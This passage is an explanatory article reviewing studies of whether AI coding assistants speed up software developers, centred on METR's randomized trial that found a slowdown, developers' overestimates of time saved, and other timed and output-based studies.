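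The idle time is also hard to interpret. Newman suggests that waiting for AI makes people lose their concentration. One developer told METR that he spent the waits on Twitter, though another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. A participant who works on an online forum said he used to look at social media while a prompt ran and carry on long after it finished, although he was more careful during the trial. Denicola also found that having his screen recorded kept him on task, with or without AI. Ordinary work with AI may therefore involve more distraction than METR observed, but the same could be true of ordinary work without it.

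Waiting matters more for agents that work on their own for longer. In coding sessions recorded by SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project, generating text took 13.6% of the time and running tools took another 22.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's 4%, because they are shares of a session's length and the person may be doing something else meanwhile. Denicola, who worked on one issue at a time during the trial, thought that running agents on many issues in parallel would be the best way to save time, because he could review one agent's work while the others were busy.

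### Inexperience with Cursor

A common objection to the trial is that the developers hadn't yet learned to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, and METR's training took half an hour. On this view, the trial measured the slowdown from learning Cursor, and developers who had mastered it would have saved time.

Becker and colleagues tested whether inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed issues made little difference. When METR grouped issues by how many hours the developer had used Cursor so far, it found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. METR's researchers also judged that the developers used Cursor about as well as they did themselves, but this is evidence of skilled use only if the researchers used it well.

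This is decent evidence that developers weren't held back by a lack of basic skills that take a few days to learn, but it is little evidence about whether they lacked skills that take months. Each developer worked about 30 hours in the trial on average, a little over half of that on issues where AI was allowed, so most of those who had never used Cursor before would have finished with far less than 50 hours of experience with it.

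METR's paper reported only one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, whose issues took about 25% less time with AI allowed. People who attribute the slowdown to inexperience with Cursor often cite this result. After publication, a second developer said he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. His issues took longer with AI, and including them changes the estimate for the group above 50 hours from about 25% less time to roughly no change. METR gives this correction in a footnote and left the original chart unchanged.

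Even without the correction, one developer's result could show very little about learning. METR randomized which issues allowed AI but did not randomize how much experience developers had with Cursor. The fast developer may have worked on a more suitable project or had a knack for prompting. Causation could also run the other way, since people whom Cursor helps are more likely to keep using it and reach 50 hours. Such a case could show at most that one experienced user saved time, and even that is uncertain with so few issues. For the participant who works on the online forum, METR's interval ran from 40% less time with AI to three times as long.

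Long-term users are also problematic as evidence because, as Becker and colleagues point out, people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Suppose a developer needs 100 minutes for a task, with or without AI. After a year of relying on AI, the same kind of task still takes 100 minutes with it but 125 without. A trial would now show that AI reduces completion time by 20%, although the developer is no faster than before.

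Denicola doubted that inexperience was a major cause. He had barely used coding agents before the trial, because his employer, Google, did not allow most outside AI tools, but he found Cursor's agent easy to learn. He thought better setup might have helped. He wrote no standing instructions for jsdom and built no special tools, because he didn't expect them to be worth the effort over a few weekends. He thought they probably would have been if he had been using agents every day. The participant who works on the online forum also kept correcting the same small style errors, many of which stored instructions could have prevented. Experienced users might therefore gain from having prepared for a particular project as well as from greater skill, but METR's trial was too short to test that.

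### Working differently because of the experiment

METR told developers to use AI as much or as little as they thought would be most productive, and afterwards asked them how they had used it. According to the counts Newman gives, developers who said they used AI as they normally would accounted for only 70 of the 246 issues. Those who said they were experimenting with it accounted for 119, and those who said they used it as much as possible accounted for 57.

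Developers who used AI as they normally would also slowed down, though somewhat less. The difference is too uncertain for METR to draw a conclusion from it, and the groups may differ in other ways because the developers chose how to work. Several developers did say that the experiment sometimes led them to use AI when it wasn't productive.

Quentin Anthony, who had the best individual result in the trial with a 38% speedup, described a form of overuse that can also happen outside an experiment. He compared a language model to a button that has a small chance of fixing the whole problem. Pressing it again is more enjoyable than debugging by hand, so people keep pressing. This would explain how someone can waste an hour on a tool they could stop using at any time. His result is weak evidence of how much other developers could gain by avoiding the habit, because the trial's individual estimates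 are imprecise.

The selection of issues and developers may also have made AI look less useful. The participant from the online forum held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones that were hard to describe in advance. METR considers the overall effect of task selection unclear, because small, well-defined issues suit both AI and an expert working alone. Developers who depended heavily on AI also had a reason not to join a trial that would take it away for half of their work. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that it would probably keep them out of future studies. This reluctance became a serious problem in METR's next experiment.

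### Wider scope and easier work

Some of the extra time may have gone into more thorough work. METR fixed the list of issues in advance, but developers could still decide how thoroughly to deal with each one. If using AI led them to add tests or tidy up nearby code, that work would account for part of the extra time on the AI-allowed issues.

Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. The p-value is 0.16, so if AI had no effect on the amount of code, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. Line counts are very noisy, partly because programs can generate huge files automatically. METR's researchers told Newman that they had examined many measures, so at least one was likely to show a spurious difference, and that they had found only a slight tendency towards more tests and comments when they read the code. AI also often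 uses more lines to do the same thing.

METR also asked developers whether their issues tended to grow in scope when they used AI. Those who said yes slowed down less than those who said no, the opposite of what one would expect if wider scope caused the slowdown. This isn't decisive, because the comparison uses small subgroups and relies on developers' impressions of their own work. One developer did say that AI led him to make tedious changes he might otherwise have skipped.

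Developers may also have accepted working more slowly with AI because it was easier. Since they were paid by the hour, they would have lost little by taking longer. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", while another noticed no difference. Denicola found getting the agent to write repetitive tests more fun than writing them himself, like an interactive game, but he didn't think it was faster.

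After the study, 11 of the 16 developers (69%) kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the developers were getting something of value from it, and doubt that a mistaken belief about speed could be the whole reason. That belief could still be a large part of the reason, because someone convinced that a tool saves a fifth of their working time has good reason to keep it, whether or not it makes the work easier.

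## Why the developers believed AI had saved them time

To estimate how much time AI has saved them, developers have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. METR instead chose at random which issues developers would do without AI, so it could compare actual times on similar issues done with and without it.

Developers can easily mistake less effort or more valuable work for time saved. Work can feel easier without taking less time, and the result can be worth more or less regardless of how long it took. Someone who reports that AI makes them more productive may mean that they save time, spend less effort or produce more valuable work, and may be right about one and wrong about another.

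### Forecasts and later estimates

METR asked developers about time savings twice. Before each coin flip, the developers forecast how long the task would take, averaging about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it, a reduction of 24%.

In an exit survey, each developer gave a single estimate of how much AI had changed their speed across all their issues. METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after developers finished their last issue. Becker and colleagues gave more weight to developers who had completed more issues, and calculated an average estimated time reduction of 20%.

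| Source | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| Developers, forecast before each issue | −24% |
| Developers, estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

The drop from 24% to 20% is weak evidence of how much the developers learned, because the 24% was calculated from forecasts for individual issues, while the 20% is the average of one overall estimate per person. But the 39-point gap between the 20% estimate and the measured result is far too large for that difference in method to explain.

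The outside experts were further off than the developers, even though they had read a description of the trial and the projects and METR had offered them up to $50, or sometimes $100, for an accurate answer. Half of the machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut the time taken by a third or more, and none predicted a slowdown. At least one economics expert did, but forecast an 82% increase in time. The experts hadn't worked on any of the issues, so their optimism can't have come from using Cursor on them. The developers probably started with a similar expectation, and weeks of work with AI barely changed it.

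### What the developers judged well

The developers had some ability to estimate time, since the issues they expected to take longer usually did. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for AI-allowed issues and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones. But an error that affects every forecast equally doesn't lower the correlation. If every issue took exactly twice as long as forecast, the correlation would still be 1.

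The published averages suggest that developers predicted fairly well how long issues would take by hand but greatly underestimated how long they would take with AI. Issues took 2.0 hours on average, and the AI-allowed ones took 34% longer than the others. With 136 issues in the AI-allowed group and 110 in the other, this implies averages of about 135 minutes with AI allowed and 100 minutes without. Developers had forecast 87 minutes with AI allowed and 106 without.

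The developers also had some sense of which issues suited AI. Becker and colleagues divided the issues into three groups by the time saving developers had forecast. The slowdown shrank as the forecast saving grew. In the top group, where developers expected to save at least a third of their time, they were no slower with AI allowed, but they didn't get the saving they expected. This comparison uses small groups and partly reflects differences between developers.

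*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a similar pattern in METR's next dataset. Allowing AI reduced completion time by about 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. This is weak support because TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour threshold after finding that higher thresholds produced larger differences.

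The developers could tell to some extent where AI would help more, so their main error was thinking that it helped on average.

### Whether an optional tool can slow someone down

In theory, METR's finding that AI slowed developers down should have been impossible, because they could ignore the AI whenever they liked. If an issue would take H minutes by hand and A minutes with AI, a developer who always chooses the faster method takes the smaller of the two, which is never more than H.

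Nobody knows A and H exactly before starting, so a realistic version of the argument has to rely on the developer's expectations. A developer who tries AI may waste half an hour on it and still have to do the issue by hand. They can still save time overall, as long as their expectations are right on average and they stop using AI when it no longer looks worthwhile.

The argument therefore assumes that developers want to finish quickly and that they know, at least on average, when AI will help. The first assumption is doubtful, since some developers were experimenting with the tools and some may have preferred easier work to faster work. The second was badly wrong in METR's trial, where developers expected AI to save time on most of their issues and so had no reason to avoid it. This is why Becker and colleagues count over-optimism among the probable causes of the slowdown.

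A few weeks of experience might not have corrected the mistake if developers couldn't tell in advance which issues AI would speed up. A developer might have ten issues that would each take 60 minutes by hand. With AI, four of them take 40 minutes each and six take 80. If she uses AI for all ten, she spends 640 minutes instead of 600, about 7% more. If she could tell the two kinds apart in advance, she would use AI for only the four it speeds up and spend 520 minutes, 80 fewer than without AI.

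Suppose an issue takes a developer 80 minutes with AI and would have taken her 60 without it. She never observes the 60 minutes, so she can easily conclude that the issue was hard. If she guesses that her 80-minute issues would have taken 100 minutes by hand and her 40-minute ones 50, she will believe that AI saved her 20% every time, and she can't tell from her recorded times that she is wrong. Doing an issue again by hand wouldn't settle the question, because she would already know the solution.

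The developers in METR's trial must have made a similar mistake, overestimating how long the work would have taken without AI. If an issue took 119 minutes with AI and the developer thought AI had cut the time by 20%, they were assuming it would have taken 149 minutes without AI (119 ÷ 0.8). The trial's estimate is 100 minutes.

Careful records wouldn't have helped one developer much. The average participant completed 8.5 AI-allowed issues and 6.9 AI-disallowed ones. Using Lijo's figures for how much the logarithms of the times varied after accounting for the forecasts, the standard error of one developer's own result would be about

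√(0.66² ÷ 8.5 + 0.60² ÷ 6.9) ≈ 0.32.

On the same logarithmic scale, a 19% slowdown and a 20% saving differ by log(1.19 ÷ 0.80), or about 0.40. That is only 1.2 standard errors, so even a developer who had recorded every minute could not have distinguished the two with any confidence.

### Why the guesses were too favourable

The developers couldn't see how long a task would have taken otherwise, which explains why a mistaken belief could survive, but not why it favoured AI. For the IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, what caused the gap. Rush replied that the study doesn't fully answer this question.

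People may judge time by what is easier to notice. *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two earlier studies that fit this idea. In one, GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, did not necessarily help participants finish tasks faster or more often, but many preferred to have it because it gave them a useful starting point. In the other, the best predictor of how productive developers felt was how often they accepted the assistant's suggestions. Developers can easily remember accepting a suggestion, but the minutes they spend checking and correcting it are spread through the rest of their work.

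People may also give too much weight to the part of the job that AI shortens most. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% of participants thought they spent less time overall on six development tasks. By the second round, 82% thought they spent less time writing code. The average answer indicated a reduction for every task except reviewing. Developers in METR's trial also spent a smaller share of their time writing code when AI was allowed, so anyone judging by coding alone would have concluded that AI was saving them time.

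Reduced effort could mislead people in the same way. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) surveyed 40 active users of one AI development tool, who reported a larger effect on mental effort than on anything else in the survey. They estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week, about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. Nobody measured those hours independently, so the survey can't show whether easier work made the savings seem larger.

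Other evidence suggests that people don't simply mistake a tool they like for one that saves time. Among 2,898 engineers in *Beyond the Commit* (2026), 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and reported savings was only 0.34. More than 100 engineers reported saving over two hours a week and were still neutral or dissatisfied. These engineers rated satisfaction and time saved differently, even if their estimates of time were wrong.

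Developers' beliefs also sometimes match the measurements. In an experiment with Java tasks, *Echoes of AI* (2025) found that participants who used AI had a 30.7% shorter median completion time and felt more productive. But this doesn't show that developers can tell whether AI has helped, because people who always expect it to help would have been right here too. A rating of how productive someone feels also can't show whether they would have estimated the time saved correctly.

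METR's own trial of early 2025 is the only study it knows of that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. The 16 developers in that trial overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points, but nobody knows how large the error usually is.

### Speed and value

Even a perfect estimate of time saved can misstate AI's value, because people change what they work on when some tasks become faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour without AI, so she produces four of each. With AI, a pull request takes half an hour, and she produces four documents and eight pull requests in the same day.

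Her speed factor depends on which list of work one counts:

- Her old work, four documents and four pull requests, took 8 hours without AI and would take 6 with it. The speed factor is 8 ÷ 6, or 1.33.
- Her new work, four documents and eight pull requests, would take 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it. The speed factor is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5.

The increase in value lies between the two. The old list leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that has become faster, and the new list includes work that wasn't worth doing when it took longer. Suppose the value of her day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so that a balance is worth more than many of one and few of the other. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

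These three figures are close together because AI only moderately changed how long a pull request takes. If a pull request took five hours without AI and one hour with it, and everything else stayed the same, the factors would be 1.67 for the old work, 2.24 for value and 3 for the new work.

METR calls a job a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. For example, an academic might spend four hours of a 40-hour week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't affect the rest of the week, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it. The academic can truthfully report working almost four times as fast, even if the website hardly matters.

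The ordering of the three measures holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. Someone who overestimates AI may spend more time on tasks where it saves little, and METR notes that the order could then reverse. METR's trial avoids much of this problem because developers listed their issues in advance, but for the same reason it can't show how much value they might gain by choosing different work.

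### METR's survey of speed and value

METR asked about speed and value separately in a survey it ran from February to April 2026 and published in May. The 349 respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. They had programmed for an average of 12 years and used AI coding agents for seven months, and half regularly used Anthropic's Claude Code.

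One question asked respondents how much faster AI made their work, and the median answer was a factor of 3. Three others asked about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to produce last month's value, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for these three ranged from 1.4 to 2.

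People gave higher answers for speed than for value, as one would expect if they had moved into Cadillac tasks, although METR had expected an even larger difference. METR also found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to two questions about value. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value without it. The wording of the questions therefore probably accounts for part of the range from 1.4 to 2.

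The sample may also have favoured enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR removed 10 of the original 359 responses for multiple signs of poor quality, such as contradictory answers. It also examined seven respondents who gave a factor of 10 or more on at least two value questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

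METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have given more accurate answers because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. AI may also be less suited to their work. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

Respondents also estimated the value factor for other dates, with medians of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The first figure is close to what developers in METR's trial had forecast, which was that AI would cut their time by 24%, a speed factor of 1.32. METR takes this as a sign that the survey captures what people really think. But the match doesn't make 1.3 a more credible measure of productivity, because the trial found that belief wrong for its own participants.

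The error in the trial gives little basis for correcting the survey, because the survey covered different people and better tools, and its respondents may have been thinking about work they would never have done without AI. Developers in the trial believed in a speed factor of 1.25 when the measured one was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. Applying the same correction to the survey would reduce its median from 3 to 2.

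### What self-reports can add

Using a model's estimates instead of people's guesses doesn't remove the main difficulty. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR's researcher regards them as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

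Epoch AI used a similar method on the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of the days when someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, they produced work that would have taken over 24 hours without AI, according to models' estimates. That share was 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI also treats such estimates as an upper limit, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. In both studies, the time without AI is still a guess, and people chose the tasks knowing that AI was available.

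Surveys are still worth running. METR's trial used small, well-defined issues and left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Trials also miss people who refuse to work without AI, some of whom report very large gains. A survey can include these people and cover all of their work. Surveys are also cheap enough to run inside AI companies, where trials are harder to arrange and the effect on AI research matters most.

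Some of the gap between survey and experimental results may also reflect better tools rather than inflated estimates. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

Developers can probably report where AI helps more reliably than how much it helps overall, since those in METR's trial could partly predict which issues would go better with AI. METR expects carefully worded questions to be useful alongside studies of how people spend their time. It also recommends asking managers and productivity researchers, who may judge the value of someone's work more objectively than the person doing it.

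Surveying the same people every year would also help. If their overestimate stayed roughly constant, a rise in their answers would reflect a real gain. But the error may change, because people who rarely work without AI have less and less recent experience for judging how long the work would take by hand.

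## Trials on tasks set by the experimenters

Researchers can avoid relying on guesses by giving everyone the same programming task, randomly assigning some participants to do it with AI and the rest without, and comparing the two groups' times. The outcome measure is fixed, and participants can't withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. Their times are also directly comparable because everyone is working towards the same result.

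This design makes the work less realistic. The task has to be new to all the participants, so nobody can draw on years of experience with the code. The researchers have to write down the requirements in advance, and the work usually counts as finished when it passes a set of tests, whether or not a maintainer would accept it. These trials also have to assign people rather than tasks to the two conditions, which makes their results less precise.

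### Trials before 2025

In the best-known trial, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023) asked 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. About half could use GitHub Copilot. The trial ran in May and June 2022, when coding assistants mainly suggested code as the programmer typed. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a 56% reduction (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%).

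The participants started from a skeleton program and could see the 12 tests their code had to pass. Timing ended when they first submitted code that passed all of them. They had a strong reason to hurry, because they earned $160 for finishing within half an hour and only $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Only 35 of the 45 people with Copilot and 35 of the 50 without it completed the task and the follow-up survey, so the averages leave out about a quarter of the participants. If slow programmers were more likely to give up when they had no AI, the comparison understates how much time Copilot saved. Four people in the group without Copilot took more than five hours, but Peng and colleagues say the result holds when those four are excluded. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

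Participants in this trial underestimated the benefit. Those who had used Copilot estimated an average productivity gain of 35%, which is too low whether it means 35% less time or 1.35 times the speed. The control group watched a one-minute demonstration, guessed how much Copilot would have helped them, and also averaged 35%. The Copilot users may therefore have been reporting their expectations more than their experience, as METR's developers seem to have done when they overestimated the benefit.

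*Vibe Coding* calls the 56% the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it reviews, and reports that every later extension to a broader population found a smaller effect. *Echoes of AI* describes two other early experiments. At ANZ Bank, about 100 participants did algorithm exercises in Python, and those with Copilot finished about 42% faster. In an experiment by Weber and colleagues (2024), 24 people did three short Python tasks, one with Copilot, one with a chatbot based on GPT-3 and one with ordinary web search. They completed more requirements per minute with either AI tool than with web search, but only nine of them were professional developers.

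A trial at Google came closer to ordinary professional work. In the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 of the company's engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers had to turn it into a service that recorded messages in Google's internal storage system, which meant searching the company's code, editing several kinds of file and updating tests. They worked in their usual editor, but on code they didn't know. Half of them used three AI features that Google had built into the editor to complete code, adjust pasted code and write code from a description.

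Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 without it, which is 16% less. Comparing the logarithms of the times gives a larger saving of about 26%, with adjustments for knowledge of the programming language and the subject but not for coding habits. By chance, 44% of the AI group normally coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and such people were faster at the task. On the logarithmic scale their advantage was 0.38, so the imbalance contributes about

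(0.44 − 0.28) × 0.38 ≈ 0.06.

Removing that from the estimated effect of −0.30 leaves −0.24, or 21% less time, which Paradis and colleagues call their best estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the saving is no longer statistically significant.

Paradis and colleagues suspect that their trial found a smaller time saving than the web server trial mainly because its participants were different. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since both trials' confidence intervals include savings of 21% to 40%.

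### Trials published in 2026

Shen and Tamkin found no significant time saving from AI assistance in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the developers had used before. Half could ask a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for help. The researchers paid participants a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could, with a limit of 35 minutes for both tasks.

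Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished. Because the limit capped the recorded times of those four people, the trial probably understates any time saved with AI. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate time saving.

An earlier pilot with 20 people did find a significant time saving. Recordings showed participants without AI struggling with basic Python, such as formatting text, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about this for the main trial. Much of the benefit in the pilot may therefore have come from details that a short reference sheet could supply, although groups of ten can easily differ by chance.

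The chatbot could write complete, correct code for both tasks when asked, so an automated grader would have given it full marks, yet access to it did not clearly save developers time. One reason is that people didn't simply ask for the answer. Of the 25 AI users whose recordings Shen and Tamkin could study, only 16 asked the chatbot to generate code, and some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. Four people who delegated all the coding averaged 19.5 minutes, while four who repeatedly asked the chatbot to find or check errors averaged 31 minutes. Those groups are tiny and the participants chose how to work, so we can't tell from these times which method is faster.

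In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, about 35% and then 25% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings to prevent this in the main trial.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by giving everyone some AI. They asked 54 computer science students to build a browser-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used Aider, an agent that edits the user's files. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. This is evidence that letting an agent write the code saves students time on a small new program, but it doesn't show how they would have done without AI.

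These trials appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024 and 2025, so they give little indication of how much time people would save with the agents of late 2026.

### Understanding and extending the code later

A trial that stops timing when the code passes its tests can miss problems that appear the next time someone works on that code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz about Trio. That is about 15% of the available points, though Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, possibly because participants without AI had encountered more errors and had to fix them.

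Balepur and colleagues tested students' understanding of their own programs and found that it was considerably worse among those who had used the agent. All the students then extended their programs using only the restricted chatbot. Overall, those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started with more complete code. Among students with equally good starting programs, those who had used the agent did worse. This second comparison is less reliable because it adjusts for the quality of the starting programs, which the agent itself affected.

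Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to two groups of novices. One group had unrestricted access, and the other had to explain generated code in their own words before adding it to their program. The two groups' programs worked about equally well, and better than those of a third group that had no AI. In a later maintenance task without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the group that had to explain the code. People can therefore use AI to build programs that work about equally well, yet differ greatly in how well they can maintain them.

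*Echoes of AI* tested whether code written with AI is harder for other developers to work with. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application. In the second, 75 new participants each extended one of the resulting programs without using AI. The researchers randomly assigned them programs written with or without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more for code written with AI, so the trial doesn't clearly show that either kind of code took less time to extend.

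Only this second phase was a randomized trial. In the first phase, the researchers assigned people to use AI if they already used it regularly and preferred to work that way, so the 30.7% saving could partly reflect differences between the two groups. About half of all participants took breaks, and many had to estimate their working time afterwards.

The results of these trials are compatible. The quizzes and maintenance tests show that people who use AI can understand their own programs less well. In the second phase of *Echoes of AI*, participants extended code that other people had written, so everyone had to learn it from scratch. The loss of understanding matters most when the same people keep working on the same code, as the developers in METR's trial had done for years.

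### A web server and an issue in jsdom

AI sped developers up on the web-server task and slowed them down in the METR trial, even though METR's developers had much better models. Task length doesn't explain the difference, since the web server took 161 minutes on average without AI and the METR issues on which AI was disallowed took about 100. An issue in jsdom, the browser software that Denicola maintains, illustrates the other differences between the trials.

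| | Web-server task | Issue in jsdom |
|---|---|---|
| Similar code in training data | Probably plentiful | Probably scarce for the particular change |
| Tests | 12, visible from the start | Developer may have to write them |
| Existing code | A small skeleton | About a million lines |
| Who accepts the result | An automated grader | The maintainer |
| Developer's experience of the code | None | Years |
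| Pay | More for finishing sooner | $150 an hour |

Simple web servers are a standard exercise in programming tutorials, so the model behind Copilot was very likely trained on many of them, although Peng and colleagues did not check. The code of jsdom is also public, and a model may have been trained on it, but the training data can't include a change that nobody has made yet.

Scarce training data and a developer's familiarity with the code mainly limit how much time AI can save. A developer who notices early that the AI isn't helping loses only a few minutes.

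Hidden requirements and a demanding maintainer can cause larger losses of time, because they add work after the AI has produced something plausible. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes by hand and an AI can draft it in 15. If visible tests show at once what is wrong and the repairs take 30 minutes, the total is 45 minutes, or 55% less than by hand. Now suppose the same draft has to fit an old project. Checking it against the project's conventions takes 40 minutes, repairing it takes 50 and responding to the maintainer takes 15. The total is then 120 minutes, or 20% more than by hand. A loss like this also requires the developer to misjudge how much work remains, because otherwise they would abandon the draft sooner.

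METR's data can partly separate the effect of review. Subtracting the time spent on fixes after review, about 15 and 9 minutes, from the average times of about 135 minutes with AI allowed and 100 without gives

120 ÷ 91 ≈ 1.32.

Stopping the clock before review would have reduced the unadjusted slowdown only from 34% to about 32%. But the maintainer's standards also affect the work before review, because developers clean up code they know someone will inspect. Nobody has measured how long METR's developers would have taken if they had only needed to pass tests.

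The Google trial makes it unlikely that a large codebase causes a slowdown by itself. Its engineers probably saved some time with AI, even though they had to find their way around the infrastructure in Google's huge shared repository. But they were working on unfamiliar code and could stop once the tests passed, so familiarity or stricter standards could still explain the slowdown in METR's trial. The Google trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and it also used different AI tools.

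None of these trials varied how common the code was in the training data or whether participants could see the tests. Researchers could measure the effect of seeing the tests by giving everyone the web-server task and randomly choosing who sees the 12 tests. To measure the effect of familiarity with the code, they could give the same issues to maintainers and newcomers and allow half of each group to use AI. METR compared contractors with maintainers but did not measure how much AI changes the time each group needs.

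## Studies that measure output instead of time

Developers rarely do the same task in ordinary work, so their completion times are hard to compare. Most researchers instead count what developers produce, using records that software projects already keep. This gives them much larger samples than timed trials and captures work that people take on only because AI has made it quick. But AI can also change the things researchers are counting, so the counts are not a fixed measure.

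### How a count can rise when useful work does not

The smallest unit of output researchers count is a line of code. Commits and pull requests are larger, and a release is a numbered version of the whole project, published for people to use.

Suppose a developer adds a search box to a website. Without AI, she spends six hours and submits one pull request of 120 lines. With AI, she also spends six hours, but she submits three pull requests, for the database query, the page and the tests, and they total 180 lines because the AI's code is wordier. Her pull requests have tripled and her lines of code have risen by 50%, but the search box is the same and took just as long to build.

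A developer who splits work into smaller pull requests raises her count, but she may do it because small pull requests are easier to review, not to game the metric. Pull request counts can also miss useful work, such as design, mentoring and reviewing other people's code.

Measures of output can mislead even when they weight each task by its difficulty. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes an engineer at a Brazilian bank who worked with four AI agents. Over nine weeks, his output rose from 0.59 to 3.21 "complexity points" per hour, a factor of 5.4. Some of that increase came from the scoring system. He spent much of the first three weeks setting up repositories, which earned no points, and later did more work on the user interface, which earned more points than other work of similar effort. The time he took to deliver each piece of work did not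 fall.

### Field experiments at companies

The largest randomized experiments took place at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a randomly chosen group of its developers early access to GitHub Copilot's code completion. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that the tool increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%.

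The results varied between companies, and each experiment was noisy on its own. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues reduced the sample from 1,746 people to 1,521, mostly by removing those who weren't software developers.

Completing 26% more tasks in the same hours means spending 21% less time on each, which happens to match the best estimate from Google's timed trial. But this conversion is valid only if tasks stay the same size and developers don't work longer hours. Developers in these experiments did whatever work came up, so neither condition is certain.

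Less experienced developers were more likely to use Copilot and gained more from it. This fits the idea that AI helps more when people have more to look up, although seniority at a company isn't the same as familiarity with a particular project.

Researchers sometimes call a study a field experiment even though nobody assigned the tool at random. Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) used the term for their study of programmers with CodeFuse, an AI coding assistant, but *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) assessed it as non-randomized. If the programmers with CodeFuse were on busier projects, part of the difference in output could be due to the projects rather than the assistant. Gambacorta and colleagues also measured output in lines of code, which Maier and colleagues avoided wherever a study offered an alternative.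 *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of the research, notes that Gambacorta and colleagues found larger gains among junior staff, as did Cui and colleagues.

Yeverechyahu and colleagues studied the effect of Copilot on the number of commits per quarter in open-source Python and Rust projects. They used a natural experiment, in which outside events determine who gets the tool. This avoids some of the problems of letting people choose, but assignment isn't random, so anything else that changed activity in those projects at the same time could look like an effect of Copilot.

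### A company that set out to double its pull requests

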